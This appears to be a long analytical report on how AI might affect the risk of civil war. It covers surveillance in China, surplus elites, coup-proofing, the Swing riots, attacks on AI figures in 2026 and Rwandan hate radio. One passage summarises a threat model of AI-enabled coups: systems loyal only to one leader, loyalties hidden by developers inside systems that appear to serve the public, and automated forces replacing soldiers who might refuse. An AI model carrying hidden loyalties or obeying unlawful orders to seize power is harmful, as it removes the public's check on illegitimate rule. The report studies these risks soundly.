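AI could also help governments collect taxes. Software can compare buyers' and sellers' invoices and flag a shop that declares less than its customers paid. If this raised revenue by 5 per cent, the gain would more than cover the loss in the example.

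Besley and Persson's model implies that spending government revenue on services everyone values reduces the incentive to fight, because it leaves less to hand out to supporters. In the earlier example, spending an extra 5 dollars a head on clinics leaves the spare revenue at 40, while giving it to supporters raises it to 45. Besley and Persson could not test this prediction because too few countries had data on public services. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model gives another reason to welcome cheap tutoring such as Ghana's Rori, provided that it doesn't improve people's ability to loot as much as their ability to work, because basic education makes labour more productive relative to capital.

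### Surveillance and repression

AI can also strengthen a government by helping it control people. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases of facial-recognition AI. It found that police and other security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest in their area.

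Security agencies bought the technology where they expected trouble, so a before-and-after comparison could not show whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how easily people can gather. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect on it in places where security agencies had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference to this effect, which suggests that the policing itself reduced unrest.

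Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, so the study measures events much less serious than rebellion. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that AI is the main source of China's political stability. The results still support modestly lowering the estimated risk of unrest in cities with good cameras, extensive records and well-organised police.

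They reveal much less about the countries where most civil wars happen. One contract in Heilongjiang Province called for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. A government without a reliable register of its citizens cannot easily build such a system, and cameras in the capital will not find rebels in the hills. This may change as the technology spreads. Chinese firms were three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in an area with recent unrest.

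AI may also let governments repress people with fewer enforcers. Dal Bó and Dal Bó modeled a government that hires people to stop looting, and found that a boom in the capital-intensive industry still increased the combined number of looters and enforcers. But their model includes only human enforcers. Chinese security agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police, which suggests that a government could expand surveillance without taking as many people out of other work.

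Even if a finished surveillance system would prevent rebellion, the transition to it could be dangerous because a group that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now, as in the earlier bargaining example. An assessor should lower the risk estimate only for surveillance that already works, and consider raising it where an armed group expects such a system.

Any estimate of a lower risk of civil war should come with a separate estimate of repression. Jailing opponents before they can organise may prevent a war, and the country would then appear peaceful in UCDP's conflict data. If Eibl and Hertog are right about why autocrats share oil money, effective surveillance would also remove one of their main reasons for sharing it, leaving people poorer as well as less free.

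## Judging whether displaced professionals would split the elite

Even a government with excellent surveillance depends on the people who run it, and on other influential people not organising against it. AI could leave some of these people without work or status. The best-known theory of how that might lead to civil war is structural-demographic theory. The sociologist Jack Goldstone, who also worked on the forecasting model of political instability, proposed it in 1991. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, later applied it to the present-day United States.

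### A theory of surplus elites

The theory begins with falling living standards. When pay lags behind economic growth, most people have more reason to support radical change, while owners and employers grow richer. Some people rise into the elite and many more try to. High office and other elite positions grow more slowly in number, so more ambitious people fail to get one. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Some of those who fail become "counter-elites", who use their skills and contacts to lead the discontented. If the state is also deep in debt and widely distrusted, it has trouble buying off its opponents or defeating them. The theory is not meant to predict the event that sets off the violence, such as a killing by police.

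Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, express this as a formula:

Political stress = mass potential × elite potential × state distress

Mass potential rises when wages fall relative to GDP per head, and when more of the population is aged 20 to 29 or lives in cities. State distress is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. For the elite term, let e be the elite's share of the population, s the number of government employees per head of population, and ε the average elite income divided by GDP per head:

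Elite potential = e / (s × ε)

Turchin and Korotayev do not count the elite. They calculate e from wages, on the assumption that more people rise into the elite when workers' pay lags. They also calculate ε, by dividing whatever workers don't receive among the members of the elite. Substituting this into the formula gives:

Elite potential = e² / (s × (1 − workers' share of GDP))

If the elite doubles in size, elite potential quadruples. Wages drive two of the three terms, so part of the evidence for a surplus elite actually reflects stagnant pay.

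The formula is also poorly suited to AI. Suppose AI cuts workers' share of GDP from 50 to 45 per cent without changing how many people work. Relative wages fall by 10 per cent, so mass potential rises by 11 per cent. But owners have more income to divide, so elite potential falls by 9 per cent, and political stress rises by only 1 per cent. Stress rises further only as the model moves more people into the elite. If a law firm replaced half its lawyers, political stress would hardly change, because the only elite positions in the formula are government jobs.

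### Heath's argument about the United States

In a Small Wars Journal article, Timothy Heath assumes an AI that can do professional work as well as people can. Earlier automation mostly hurt workers with less education and eliminated an estimated 400,000 American jobs between 1990 and 2007. Heath expects this AI to displace lawyers, analysts, programmers and financial staff, and to create far fewer good jobs than it destroys.

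Heath also assumes that much of the public is already discontented. Working-class fortunes have stagnated or worsened since the 1970s, and trust in government has rarely exceeded 20 per cent since 2008. Heath thinks a united elite can generally manage this discontent, because ordinary people lack organisation and resources.

The premise that the United States already has a growing surplus of would-be elites is more doubtful. Heath points out that even ten years after graduation, more than half of graduates are underemployed, meaning they work in jobs that don't need a degree. But Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found underemployment was no more common than three decades earlier. If underemployment has not risen, it is a poor explanation for why politics has become less stable.

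The displaced professionals would then supply the leaders that the public lacks. Heath argues that they have contacts in the army, government and business, and would find a ready audience. This description fits a senior official who loses a job better than a 23-year-old who never got one, but young people have lost the most so far.

In the last step, the state tries to suppress insurrections led by counter-elites, and the attempt sets off civil war or revolution. Heath thinks democracies could be especially vulnerable because they are less willing to purge or terrorise surplus elites, though rival factions may be tempted to use political institutions against each other. The article does not explain how counter-elites would overcome the usual difficulties of starting an armed group.

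To show the danger is serious, Heath cites a warning from Turchin and Goldstone that about 75 per cent of past societies in this predicament suffered some form of political collapse, such as civil war or revolution. The figure has no time limit. A 75 per cent chance of collapse is equivalent to 13 per cent a year if spread over ten years, but only 2.7 per cent a year over fifty. The figure also depends on which societies the theorists chose to study.

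### How well the theory has done

Turchin predicted in *Nature* in 2010 that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev checked this forecast against news-based data that ran to 2018. Riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations had each become about ten times as frequent in the United States and had risen sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Unrest in these countries had been declining for decades when Turchin made the forecast, so he was predicting a reversal of the trend.

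Still, the forecast was easy to fulfil. Turchin had not said how much unrest would count as success, and the starting level was very low. Most of the increase was peaceful, and none of the five countries had a civil war. In the United States, demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the 1960s. The similar timing across the five countries could also reflect a shared cause, such as the aftermath of the financial crisis. Turchin has also described a separate 50-year rhythm of violence that was due to peak in the United States around 2020, which could also explain a turbulent decade there.

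The historical cases have a different weakness, which is that nearly all of them are crises. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty that researchers have studied in detail, including the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the fall of the Ming dynasty. To learn how often surplus elites lead to collapse, researchers would also need to study societies that had surplus elites but no crisis. Turchin and Korotayev concede that the first tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had used some of the same data to build the theory, but they argue that later studies brought in new data.

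Mounk mainly objects that Turchin's definitions shift. Turchin sometimes defines the elite by income and sometimes by rare positions such as elected office. Francis Fukuyama, whom Mounk quotes, found the label applied variously to the top 1 per cent of earners, the top 10 per cent and any professional with a degree. The periods of instability are just as loosely defined. One runs from the 1970s to the present, yet in Turchin and Korotayev's own data American riots peaked in the late 1960s and stayed low until 2010.

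Mounk accepts that a surplus of graduates can destabilise a country. In 1960, South Korean law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. In the United States, by contrast, households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree had a median income of 117,600 dollars around 2024, compared with 80,610 dollars for all households. More people have always wanted to be novelists and professors than could succeed, but Mounk argues that nearly all of those who fail can find decent work, for example as advertising executives or university administrators.

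AI could undermine that reply, because the fallback jobs are office jobs too. If they disappeared along with the jobs professionals wanted first, the United States would start to resemble South Korea in 1960. That would be a reason to take Heath's scenario more seriously, but the theory would still not provide a probability of civil war. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) makes a forecast for Japan up to 2050. This will be a better test of the theory if the paper states clearly what would count as failure.

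### Unemployed graduates and the Arab Spring

The uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 are the usual modern example of what frustrated graduates can do. Mohamed Bouazizi, the fruit seller whose suicide started them, had no university degree, but many people believed he did. The rumour spread because so many Tunisian graduates were out of work.

Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, point out that eight of the twenty countries with the largest gains in schooling between 1980 and 2010 were in the Arab League. They explain the Arab Spring protests partly by opportunity cost. Education makes people better at both paid work and politics, so when the work pays badly, educated people give up less by spending time on protest. In countries with large gains in schooling, people were more willing to demonstrate, but only if unemployment was also high.

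Across countries between 1990 and 2009, leaders were more likely to change where unemployment was high and schooling had risen sharply. Campante and Chor warn that they have not established cause, and their measure counts election defeats and revolutions alike. Of 19 countries outside the Middle East with high unemployment and large schooling gains, 13 changed leaders between 2005 and 2009. Most were democracies, where voters could remove a government without an uprising.

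Surveys of individuals complicate this account. Paasonen (2020), in *Are the unhappy unemployed to blame for unrest?*, analysed answers from more than 14,000 people in twelve Arab countries. Unemployed people were no more likely than employed people to have joined the Arab Spring protests, even among the highly educated. Interest in politics predicted protest, and the unemployed were less satisfied with their lives but not particularly interested in politics.

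People with bad jobs may be more likely to join protests or political violence than people with no job. Campante and Chor also found that educated people who earned less than their background would predict were more active in protest. *It's not just about jobs* (Paasonen, 2025) studied young people in five Arab countries and again found no clear difference between the employed and the unemployed. But those who worked few hours, disliked their work or had an ambiguous employment status were more likely to take part in both demonstrations and political violence. A translator who has only a few hours of freelance work a week because of AI may therefore be more likely to protest than one with no work, yet would not be counted in the unemployment rate.

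Evidence on armed conflict is more reassuring. AERA's *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* (2018) reports that researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo reviewed 42 statistical studies and concluded that more education, including at university level, goes with less armed conflict. Terrorists do tend to be well educated, but probably because terrorist groups pick the most capable recruits. An earlier summary, Østby and Urdal's *Education and Conflict* (2017), reported that rapid growth in higher education is not a threat, but that unequal education between groups raises the risk. A study summarised by GSDRC, a research service on development, linked youth unemployment to armed conflict in developing countries, but the link was weaker where people had more education.

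Frustrated graduates also need an organisation to mobilise. Morocco, Tunisia and Egypt all had many jobless graduates with similar grievances, but a Belfer Center memo finds that unemployed graduates formed associations only in Morocco and Tunisia, which had a strong tradition of left-wing student unions. In *Youth cohort size, structural socioeconomic conditions, and youth protest behavior*, Nkansah (2022) finds that a large young population with high unemployment and high university enrolment is associated with fewer demonstrations in democracies, and attributes this to a lack of resources.

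Such protests can still bring down a government. GZERO Media's *The kids are not alright* cites youth unemployment above 20 per cent as a factor in the violent protests that toppled Nepal's government in September 2025. What happens next depends heavily on the army. In Yemen in 2011, a general who commanded his own armoured division sided with the protesters, and his troops later fought units under the president's son.

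### Rivals who command soldiers

The evidence is stronger for splits among people who already control armed men. Roessler (2011) asked in *The Enemy Within* why African rulers shut ethnic groups out of government when doing so invites rebellion. Suppose a president and a general from different ethnic groups seized power together. Each has loyal officers, and neither can prove that he won't use them against the other. Dismissing the general protects the president from a coup. But the general keeps his military experience and contacts, and he returns to a community that has just lost its place in the state.

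Roessler found that excluding an ethnic group lowered the risk of a coup but raised the risk of civil war. In the first three years after a purge, the ruler's former co-conspirators and their ethnic group were sixteen times as likely to rebel as they had been while in government. Cederman, Wimmer and Min found a fivefold increase worldwide for groups that had recently lost status. The effect was presumably larger in Roessler's study because the purged groups had already helped to seize power by force. Sharing power is the obvious remedy, but it raises the risk of a coup again.

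Rulers also protect themselves by creating a second force, such as a presidential guard, to watch the army. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, counted the ground forces that could stop a coup in 49 African states between 1970 and 2000. With other conditions held at their median, the yearly chance of a new armed conflict with at least 25 deaths rose with each additional force.

| Ground forces able to stop a coup | Yearly chance of a new armed conflict |
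| --- | --- |
| One | 1.1% |
| Two | 1.8% |
| Three | 3.2% |
| Four | 5.9% |

Powell attributes the effect to rulers weakening the regular army and keeping their best troops for themselves. President Mobutu of Zaire refused to send his well-trained presidential division against rebels, even as the ordinary army collapsed. The figures may overstate the effect, since rulers who expect violence have more reason to create extra forces.

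In Powell's model, the odds of a new conflict were 5.6 times as high in a year with a coup attempt, partly because the bloodiest coups are themselves counted as armed conflicts. Few coup attempts lead to civil war, but a rival armed force makes escalation more likely, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. A separate force with its own commander can keep fighting, whereas soldiers in a single army can quickly join whichever side seems to be winning. De Bruin told Hamilton College that rival forces make coups fail more often but do not deter them.

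### When leaders no longer need people to obey

A leader who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Officials can also refuse to falsify a vote count or prosecute an innocent opponent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state might openly deploy systems that obey only one person. Developers might hide such loyalties in systems that appear to serve the public, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself. No such coup has happened, and the argument is about what AI would make possible, not how likely it is. Designers could preserve the check by building systems that refuse unlawful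 orders.

A successful AI-enabled coup might not cause a civil war. If one person controlled a fully automated army and police force, opponents might be unable to fight back, and the result would be dictatorship. War seems more likely while automation is incomplete. For example, a president might directly control a new force of armed drones while the generals still command most of the soldiers. The country would then have two armed forces that could fight each other, and the generals would have a reason to act before they became dispensable. It is unclear whether a drone force could hold a capital as a presidential guard can, so Powell's figures are only a loose guide.

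AI could also make Roessler's problem worse. A ruler includes rival groups in government partly because they supply officers, administrators and local knowledge. If software can replace those people, the ruler loses less by excluding the groups, but for some years the groups may still have the weapons and contacts to rebel.

### Signs to look for

Signs concerning armed force deserve the most weight. An assessor can check how many ground forces could resist a coup, whom each reports to, and whether the ruler has recently dismissed allies from a particular ethnic group. Purchases of autonomous weapons matter more if the force that uses them answers to the leader's office instead of the normal chain of command. The assessor should also check whether one person can, without anyone else's approval, change the instructions of AI systems used by the police, courts or election authorities.

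Underpaid and part-time graduates are worth counting along with unemployed professionals. Their discontent matters more if they have unions or associations, belong mostly to an excluded group, or have allies among serving or recently dismissed officers. If none of these is true, an assessor should raise the estimated likelihood of protest, and perhaps of a change of government, but leave the estimate for civil war almost unchanged.

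For the United States, even large losses of professional jobs would not by themselves justify raising the estimated risk of civil war above the starting range of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year. Rival chains of command within the armed forces, or open disagreement among commanders about whose orders are lawful, would be a much better reason to raise it.

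## Judging whether protest and sabotage would grow into armed conflict

People who lose work to AI can riot, smash equipment or attack those they blame, even without powerful allies. Such violence is far more common than civil war, so an assessor has to judge how likely it is to grow into organised fighting.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The closest historical test is the Swing riots in the English countryside, named after Captain Swing, an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. From 1830 to 1832, farm workers and village craftsmen committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and violence against the authorities across 45 counties. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. These machines separated grain from its husks, a job that had earned labourers up to half of their winter income when done by hand. One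 worker with a horse-driven machine could do the work of five.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, such as farm sale notices, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. They then matched the machines to riot records in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

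This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish may have led to both machines and unrest, which would exaggerate it. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soil because heavy clay holds water and is hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Heavy-soil parishes had about as much unrest as the others before 1830, but much less once the machines had spread.

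A parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused about 6.5 riots (0.214 ÷ 0.033). This estimate is surprisingly large, since the average parish had only 0.31 riots and a direct comparison of parishes gives about 0.35 extra riots per machine.

Much of the difference probably comes from gaps in the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had any advertisement for one. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine, the 6.5 riots should be spread over nine machines, or roughly 0.7 riots each. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. Machines were only one of several causes. The harvest had been poor, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and riots were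 more common near the Kent village where the first one broke out.

The machines were less likely to lead to riots where there were other jobs nearby. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half, presumably because a labourer who lost winter work could look for a job in town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These results are only suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on half of the data and Caprettini and Voth had to rely on direct comparisons instead.

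An assessor should therefore ask what other work displaced workers could find near home. A call-centre worker in Manila has more options than one in a town with a single large employer. AI could also remove several of those options at once, whereas the threshing machine did not eliminate mill jobs.

Caprettini and Voth point out that recent technologies have mostly been less disruptive than the threshing machine. These technologies replaced relatively small groups, such as telephone operators, over a longer period, and often created skilled jobs. Threshing machines took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no new skilled work. AI's effect on jobs in the United States has so far been closer to the gradual change caused by other recent technologies.

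### Why the riots did not become a civil war

The Swing rioters mostly wanted higher wages and fewer machines, and farmers could grant both without a change of government. Riots were rarer in parishes that had probably sent fewer men to the Napoleonic Wars, which suggests that former soldiers took part, but the rioters did not form military units or hold any territory. No regiment joined them, and army units put down the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities never carried out most of them.

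The rioters destroyed much property but killed hardly anyone, so the riots would not count as an armed conflict, or even as deadly protest, under UCDP's rules. Still, Caprettini and Voth credit them with helping to bring about institutional reform, and in 1832 Parliament gave more men the vote, though not farm labourers.

All the parishes in the study had the same government and army, so comparing them can show that labour-saving machines cause riots, but not what makes riots turn into war. If soldiers had gone unpaid that winter, or if a rebel force had already been operating in Kent, the same grievances might have led to war.

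### Voting against automation

In rich democracies, automation has mainly changed how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that regions and people in western Europe more exposed to industrial robots gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties in elections. To separate cause from correlation, they predicted robot use in each country from how quickly other countries were installing robots.

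These voters' move to the right is puzzling. Jacobs (2026) observes in *What is Work For?* that many people who lose income have turned to populist parties that often oppose generous welfare, when they would be expected to vote for more of it. This has happened even where the state already compensates them. One explanation is that work also provides status and purpose, which a welfare payment does not replace.

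Jacobs tested this idea in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay. They were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the keenest to dismantle existing political institutions. But expecting AI to damage jobs in their own industry was linked to a much steeper rise in political pessimism, and in the belief that the system is "rigged", among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or prestige than among those who valued it mainly for the pay.

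Some of the answers were less angry. Workers who thought AI was likely to take their job would leave it for a smaller guaranteed income than other workers wanted. Jacobs cautions that the direction of causation is unclear, since pessimistic people may both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

Believing that the system is rigged is very different from taking up arms, and a survey of this size could not identify the few people who might. Voting can also replace violence, as long as the losers accept the result. But a shift in votes can raise the risk of civil war indirectly. If displaced workers help elect a party that removes an ethnic minority from government, that minority becomes a newly excluded group, the kind most likely to rebel.

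### Attacks linked to AI in 2026

Some opponents of AI have turned to violence. On 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson and his son were unhurt. Gibson had supported a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, and a city commission had approved it five days before the shooting, according to Good Morning America (2026). Many people around the city opposed data centres, but Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes the shooting as the first time that opposition had turned violent.

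Four days later, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the same man threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, faces federal charges as well as state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. According to a federal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had written of "our impending extinction" through AI.

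He has pleaded not guilty. In May, his lawyer told reporters that the defendant had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI and that a mental health crisis explained his actions (Associated Press, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If the defence is right, the case is weak evidence of how ordinary opponents of AI behave.

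In June, the FBI announced that it had foiled a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The National reports that, according to the Justice Department, opposition to AI data centres was one of the motives. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes a looser connection. It says an affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group, and that one of the group's several complaints was about how much water data centres use. It is therefore doubtful whether the plot should count as anti-AI violence.

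Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, writes that violence against technology is accelerating, and The National reports a sharp rise in plots against 5G towers and similar infrastructure in the United States and Canada. But two attacks and a foiled plot with mixed motives are too few to show a trend in violence against AI. Neither attack killed anyone, and the two are not known to be connected.

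The reported motives were fear of human extinction, a local building project and water use, not job loss. An assessor who looked only at incomes would have missed all three. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that expectations about AI could cause major social conflict before the technology has had the predicted effects. It compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. Warnings from AI companies about mass unemployment could similarly make people angry even if the jobs never disappear.

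Most opponents of AI have used peaceful methods, and some have got results. By June, 14 states were considering a pause on new data centres while they studied the effects, and New York has since announced one. In Indianapolis, the dispute has fuelled election campaigns against Gibson and other councillors, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

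### The accountability gap

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues that AI creates a distinct kind of grievance because it can do harm without anyone clearly deciding to. Suppose a computer system stops a family's benefits. The official at the counter did not make the decision, the programmer had never heard of the family, and the minister only approved the budget. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap. People who find nobody to hold responsible, and no court or office that will hear them, may turn on whoever or whatever is visible. For instance, they may target a local politician who approved a data centre because they cannot reach the technology company.

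Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) summarises the argument that AI can harm people's livelihoods, their trust in government, and their personal lives and communities. In each case, AI may spread faster than laws and institutions can adapt, so that people believe they have no legitimate way to seek redress. Veilleux-Lepage concludes that making someone answerable for AI decisions would also help prevent terrorism.

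This is a framework, not a test, and the attacks of April 2026 fit it awkwardly. Altman runs the company he was attacked over, and Gibson had publicly supported the project named in the note. In both cases the attacker seems to have known whom to blame. The farm labourers of 1830 also knew which farmer had bought the machine. The framework can explain such attacks by treating the victims as substitutes for a larger system, but then it can explain an attack on almost anyone, which makes it hard to disprove.

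The accountability gap might even make rebellion less likely. Rebel leaders need to persuade many people that one opponent is responsible for their troubles, which is harder when blame is spread among programmers, managers and foreign companies. The gap could therefore lead to more lone attacks but fewer organised ones.

Researchers could test the theory by comparing similar places where AI makes the same kind of decision, such as who receives benefits, but only some places have a named official who can overturn it. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, threats and attacks should be more common in the places without such an official. Until someone does this, an assessor can use the theory to look for grievances that income figures miss, but not to raise an estimate of the risk of civil war by any particular amount.

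### How unrest becomes armed conflict

If a hundred lone attackers each killed one person in a year, it would be a national crisis but not an internal armed conflict, because no organised group would be fighting the government. Such a group needs weapons and money, but it also needs new leaders to replace those the police arrest, which is why elite defectors matter. Germany's Volcano Group, which sabotaged a Tesla factory, has a name and a political message, but sabotage can continue for years without becoming a war.

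Territory matters because a group that controls a few villages or city districts can tax, recruit and train there. Gaining that control is much harder in a country whose police can reach every address within an hour. Attacks on data centres would probably not develop into an insurgency on their own, partly because damaging a building does not give the attackers territory to govern, even though it may cost the owner a fortune.

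A government's response can help turn a protest movement into an armed one. The political scientist Mark Lichbach argued in 1987 that opponents of a government switch between peaceful and violent methods depending on which the government punishes. Will Moore later found this pattern in several decades of data on Peru and Sri Lanka. A government that arrests arsonists but lets people march, sue and vote gives its opponents a reason to choose peaceful methods. If a government shoots at marchers, peaceful protest becomes nearly as dangerous as fighting and achieves less.

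In Syria in 2011, security forces fired on largely peaceful crowds. Soldiers deserted, some because they would not shoot, and formed armed groups that brought weapons, training and officers to the opposition. Within about a year the country was in a civil war. The government could kill many people but could not keep its whole army loyal, so the size of its security forces was a poor measure of its strength.

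Rich democracies can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Catholics in Northern Ireland began marching for fairer housing and voting rules in 1968. The Irish Republican Army had been almost inactive, but after severe rioting in 1969 it split and one wing rearmed. In January 1972, British soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march in Londonderry, and many young Catholics joined the armed struggle. Nearly 500 people died that year. The conflict passed the 25-death threshold for an internal armed conflict, but it never killed 1,000 people in a year. Britain's wealth and capable government did not prevent it, but the rebels had an existing organisation, an excluded community to recruit from and a border to cross, all of which the opponents of data centres lack.

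Abrams reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a possible national security threat, and warns that this could confirm the protesters' suspicions. Veilleux-Lepage and Mauro Lubrano, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, also caution against treating organised opposition as extremism. Monitoring is far milder than shooting at a crowd, and police have good reason to look for the next person with a gun. Bans on meetings or prosecutions for peaceful campaigning would be more worrying.

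The chance that unrest escalates matters more to an estimate than how often unrest occurs. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of serious unrest each year, and one outbreak in a hundred grows into an internal armed conflict. Unrest then accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the country's yearly risk of armed conflict. If AI doubled the frequency of unrest, the risk would rise by another 0.1 points. If one outbreak in ten escalated instead, the same doubling would add one percentage point. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that unrest over AI is as likely to escalate as other unrest. It may well be less likely to, because disputes over jobs and buildings are easier to settle than disputes over who rules the country.

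In a country with a loyal army, working courts and no armed group, an assessor can expect more riots and sabotage without raising the estimated risk of armed conflict much. The estimate should rise if attackers who seemed separate turn out to share money, training or a commander, or if security forces start killing protesters. As with lost income, the estimate should start higher where rebels are already fighting.

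## Learning from radio, mobile phones and social media

Whether unrest spreads also depends on what people hear and whom they can reach. Someone deciding whether to join an attack wants to know who else is coming, where to go and whether the police will interfere. A new medium can change the answers even if nobody's income changes.

Researchers have looked for three effects of these technologies. Persuasion changes what people want or believe, for example by convincing them that their neighbours are planning to kill them. Coordination helps people who already want to fight agree on a time and a place. Detection helps the government find them, because villagers can phone in tips and the army can intercept calls. The best evidence on persuasion comes from radio, while most evidence on coordination and detection comes from mobile phones. Social media can have all three effects at once, which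 makes them hard to separate.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Their allies had founded a popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), whose presenters called Tutsi people cockroaches and demanded their extermination. Under UCDP's rules, most of these killings count as one-sided violence, but they took place during a civil war that Tutsi-led rebels had begun in 1990. RTLM went on air only in July 1993, so it cannot have started that war. The case is evidence of how far broadcasts can draw people into violence that others organise.

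*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills as a natural experiment. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, and whether there is one in the way is largely luck. Yanagizawa-Drott compared 1,065 villages with others in the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by other civilians.

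Where RTLM's radio coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 per cent more people took part in the genocide. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so the content of RTLM's broadcasts seems to have been the cause.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total, to RTLM. Broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages with reception and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages, together 29 per cent of militia participants. The remaining 29,000 or so took part outside the militias, where they made up 7 per cent of participants.

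In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus argues that radio explains little of the killing in the Rwandan genocide. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. He also found that the most inflammatory known broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, after most of the victims had been killed. However, only four of the 34 surviving transcripts he analysed are known to come from the first month.

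Straus doubted that RTLM's signal reached much of the country, partly because a technician had testified that its transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott used government data that listed the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts, which weakens this part of the objection.

Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less about the size of the effect than it first appears. About 15 per cent of Straus's respondents said that radio led them to take part, which is more than the 10 per cent that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to it. A man recruited by a militia leader in a bar would also have had no reason to mention radio, even if the leader had listened to RTLM that morning. Straus calls the effects of radio "marginal and conditional", and *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* credits radio with encouraging some of the most violent perpetrators and strengthening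 the hardliners' hold on power. Straus's later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), comes to the same conclusion.

A more technical objection is that radio reception is a poor measure of who heard the broadcasts. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio, while only about 20 per cent of people had reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. Farmers may have carried radios to fields on higher ground, where they could pick up the signal. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told his neighbours what he had heard. Danning, who worked for a free-speech organisation, also found that data on radio reception did not help to predict how many people took part in the genocide in villages left out when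 the model was fitted.

This last result is weaker evidence against an effect of radio than it seems, because something that caused a tenth of participation might barely improve a forecast. Random errors in measuring who listened would also tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The 10 per cent figure is plausible, but it could easily be off by half in either direction.

The effect of propaganda also depends on what its audience already believes. Danning describes research which found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been common and reduced them where it had been rare.

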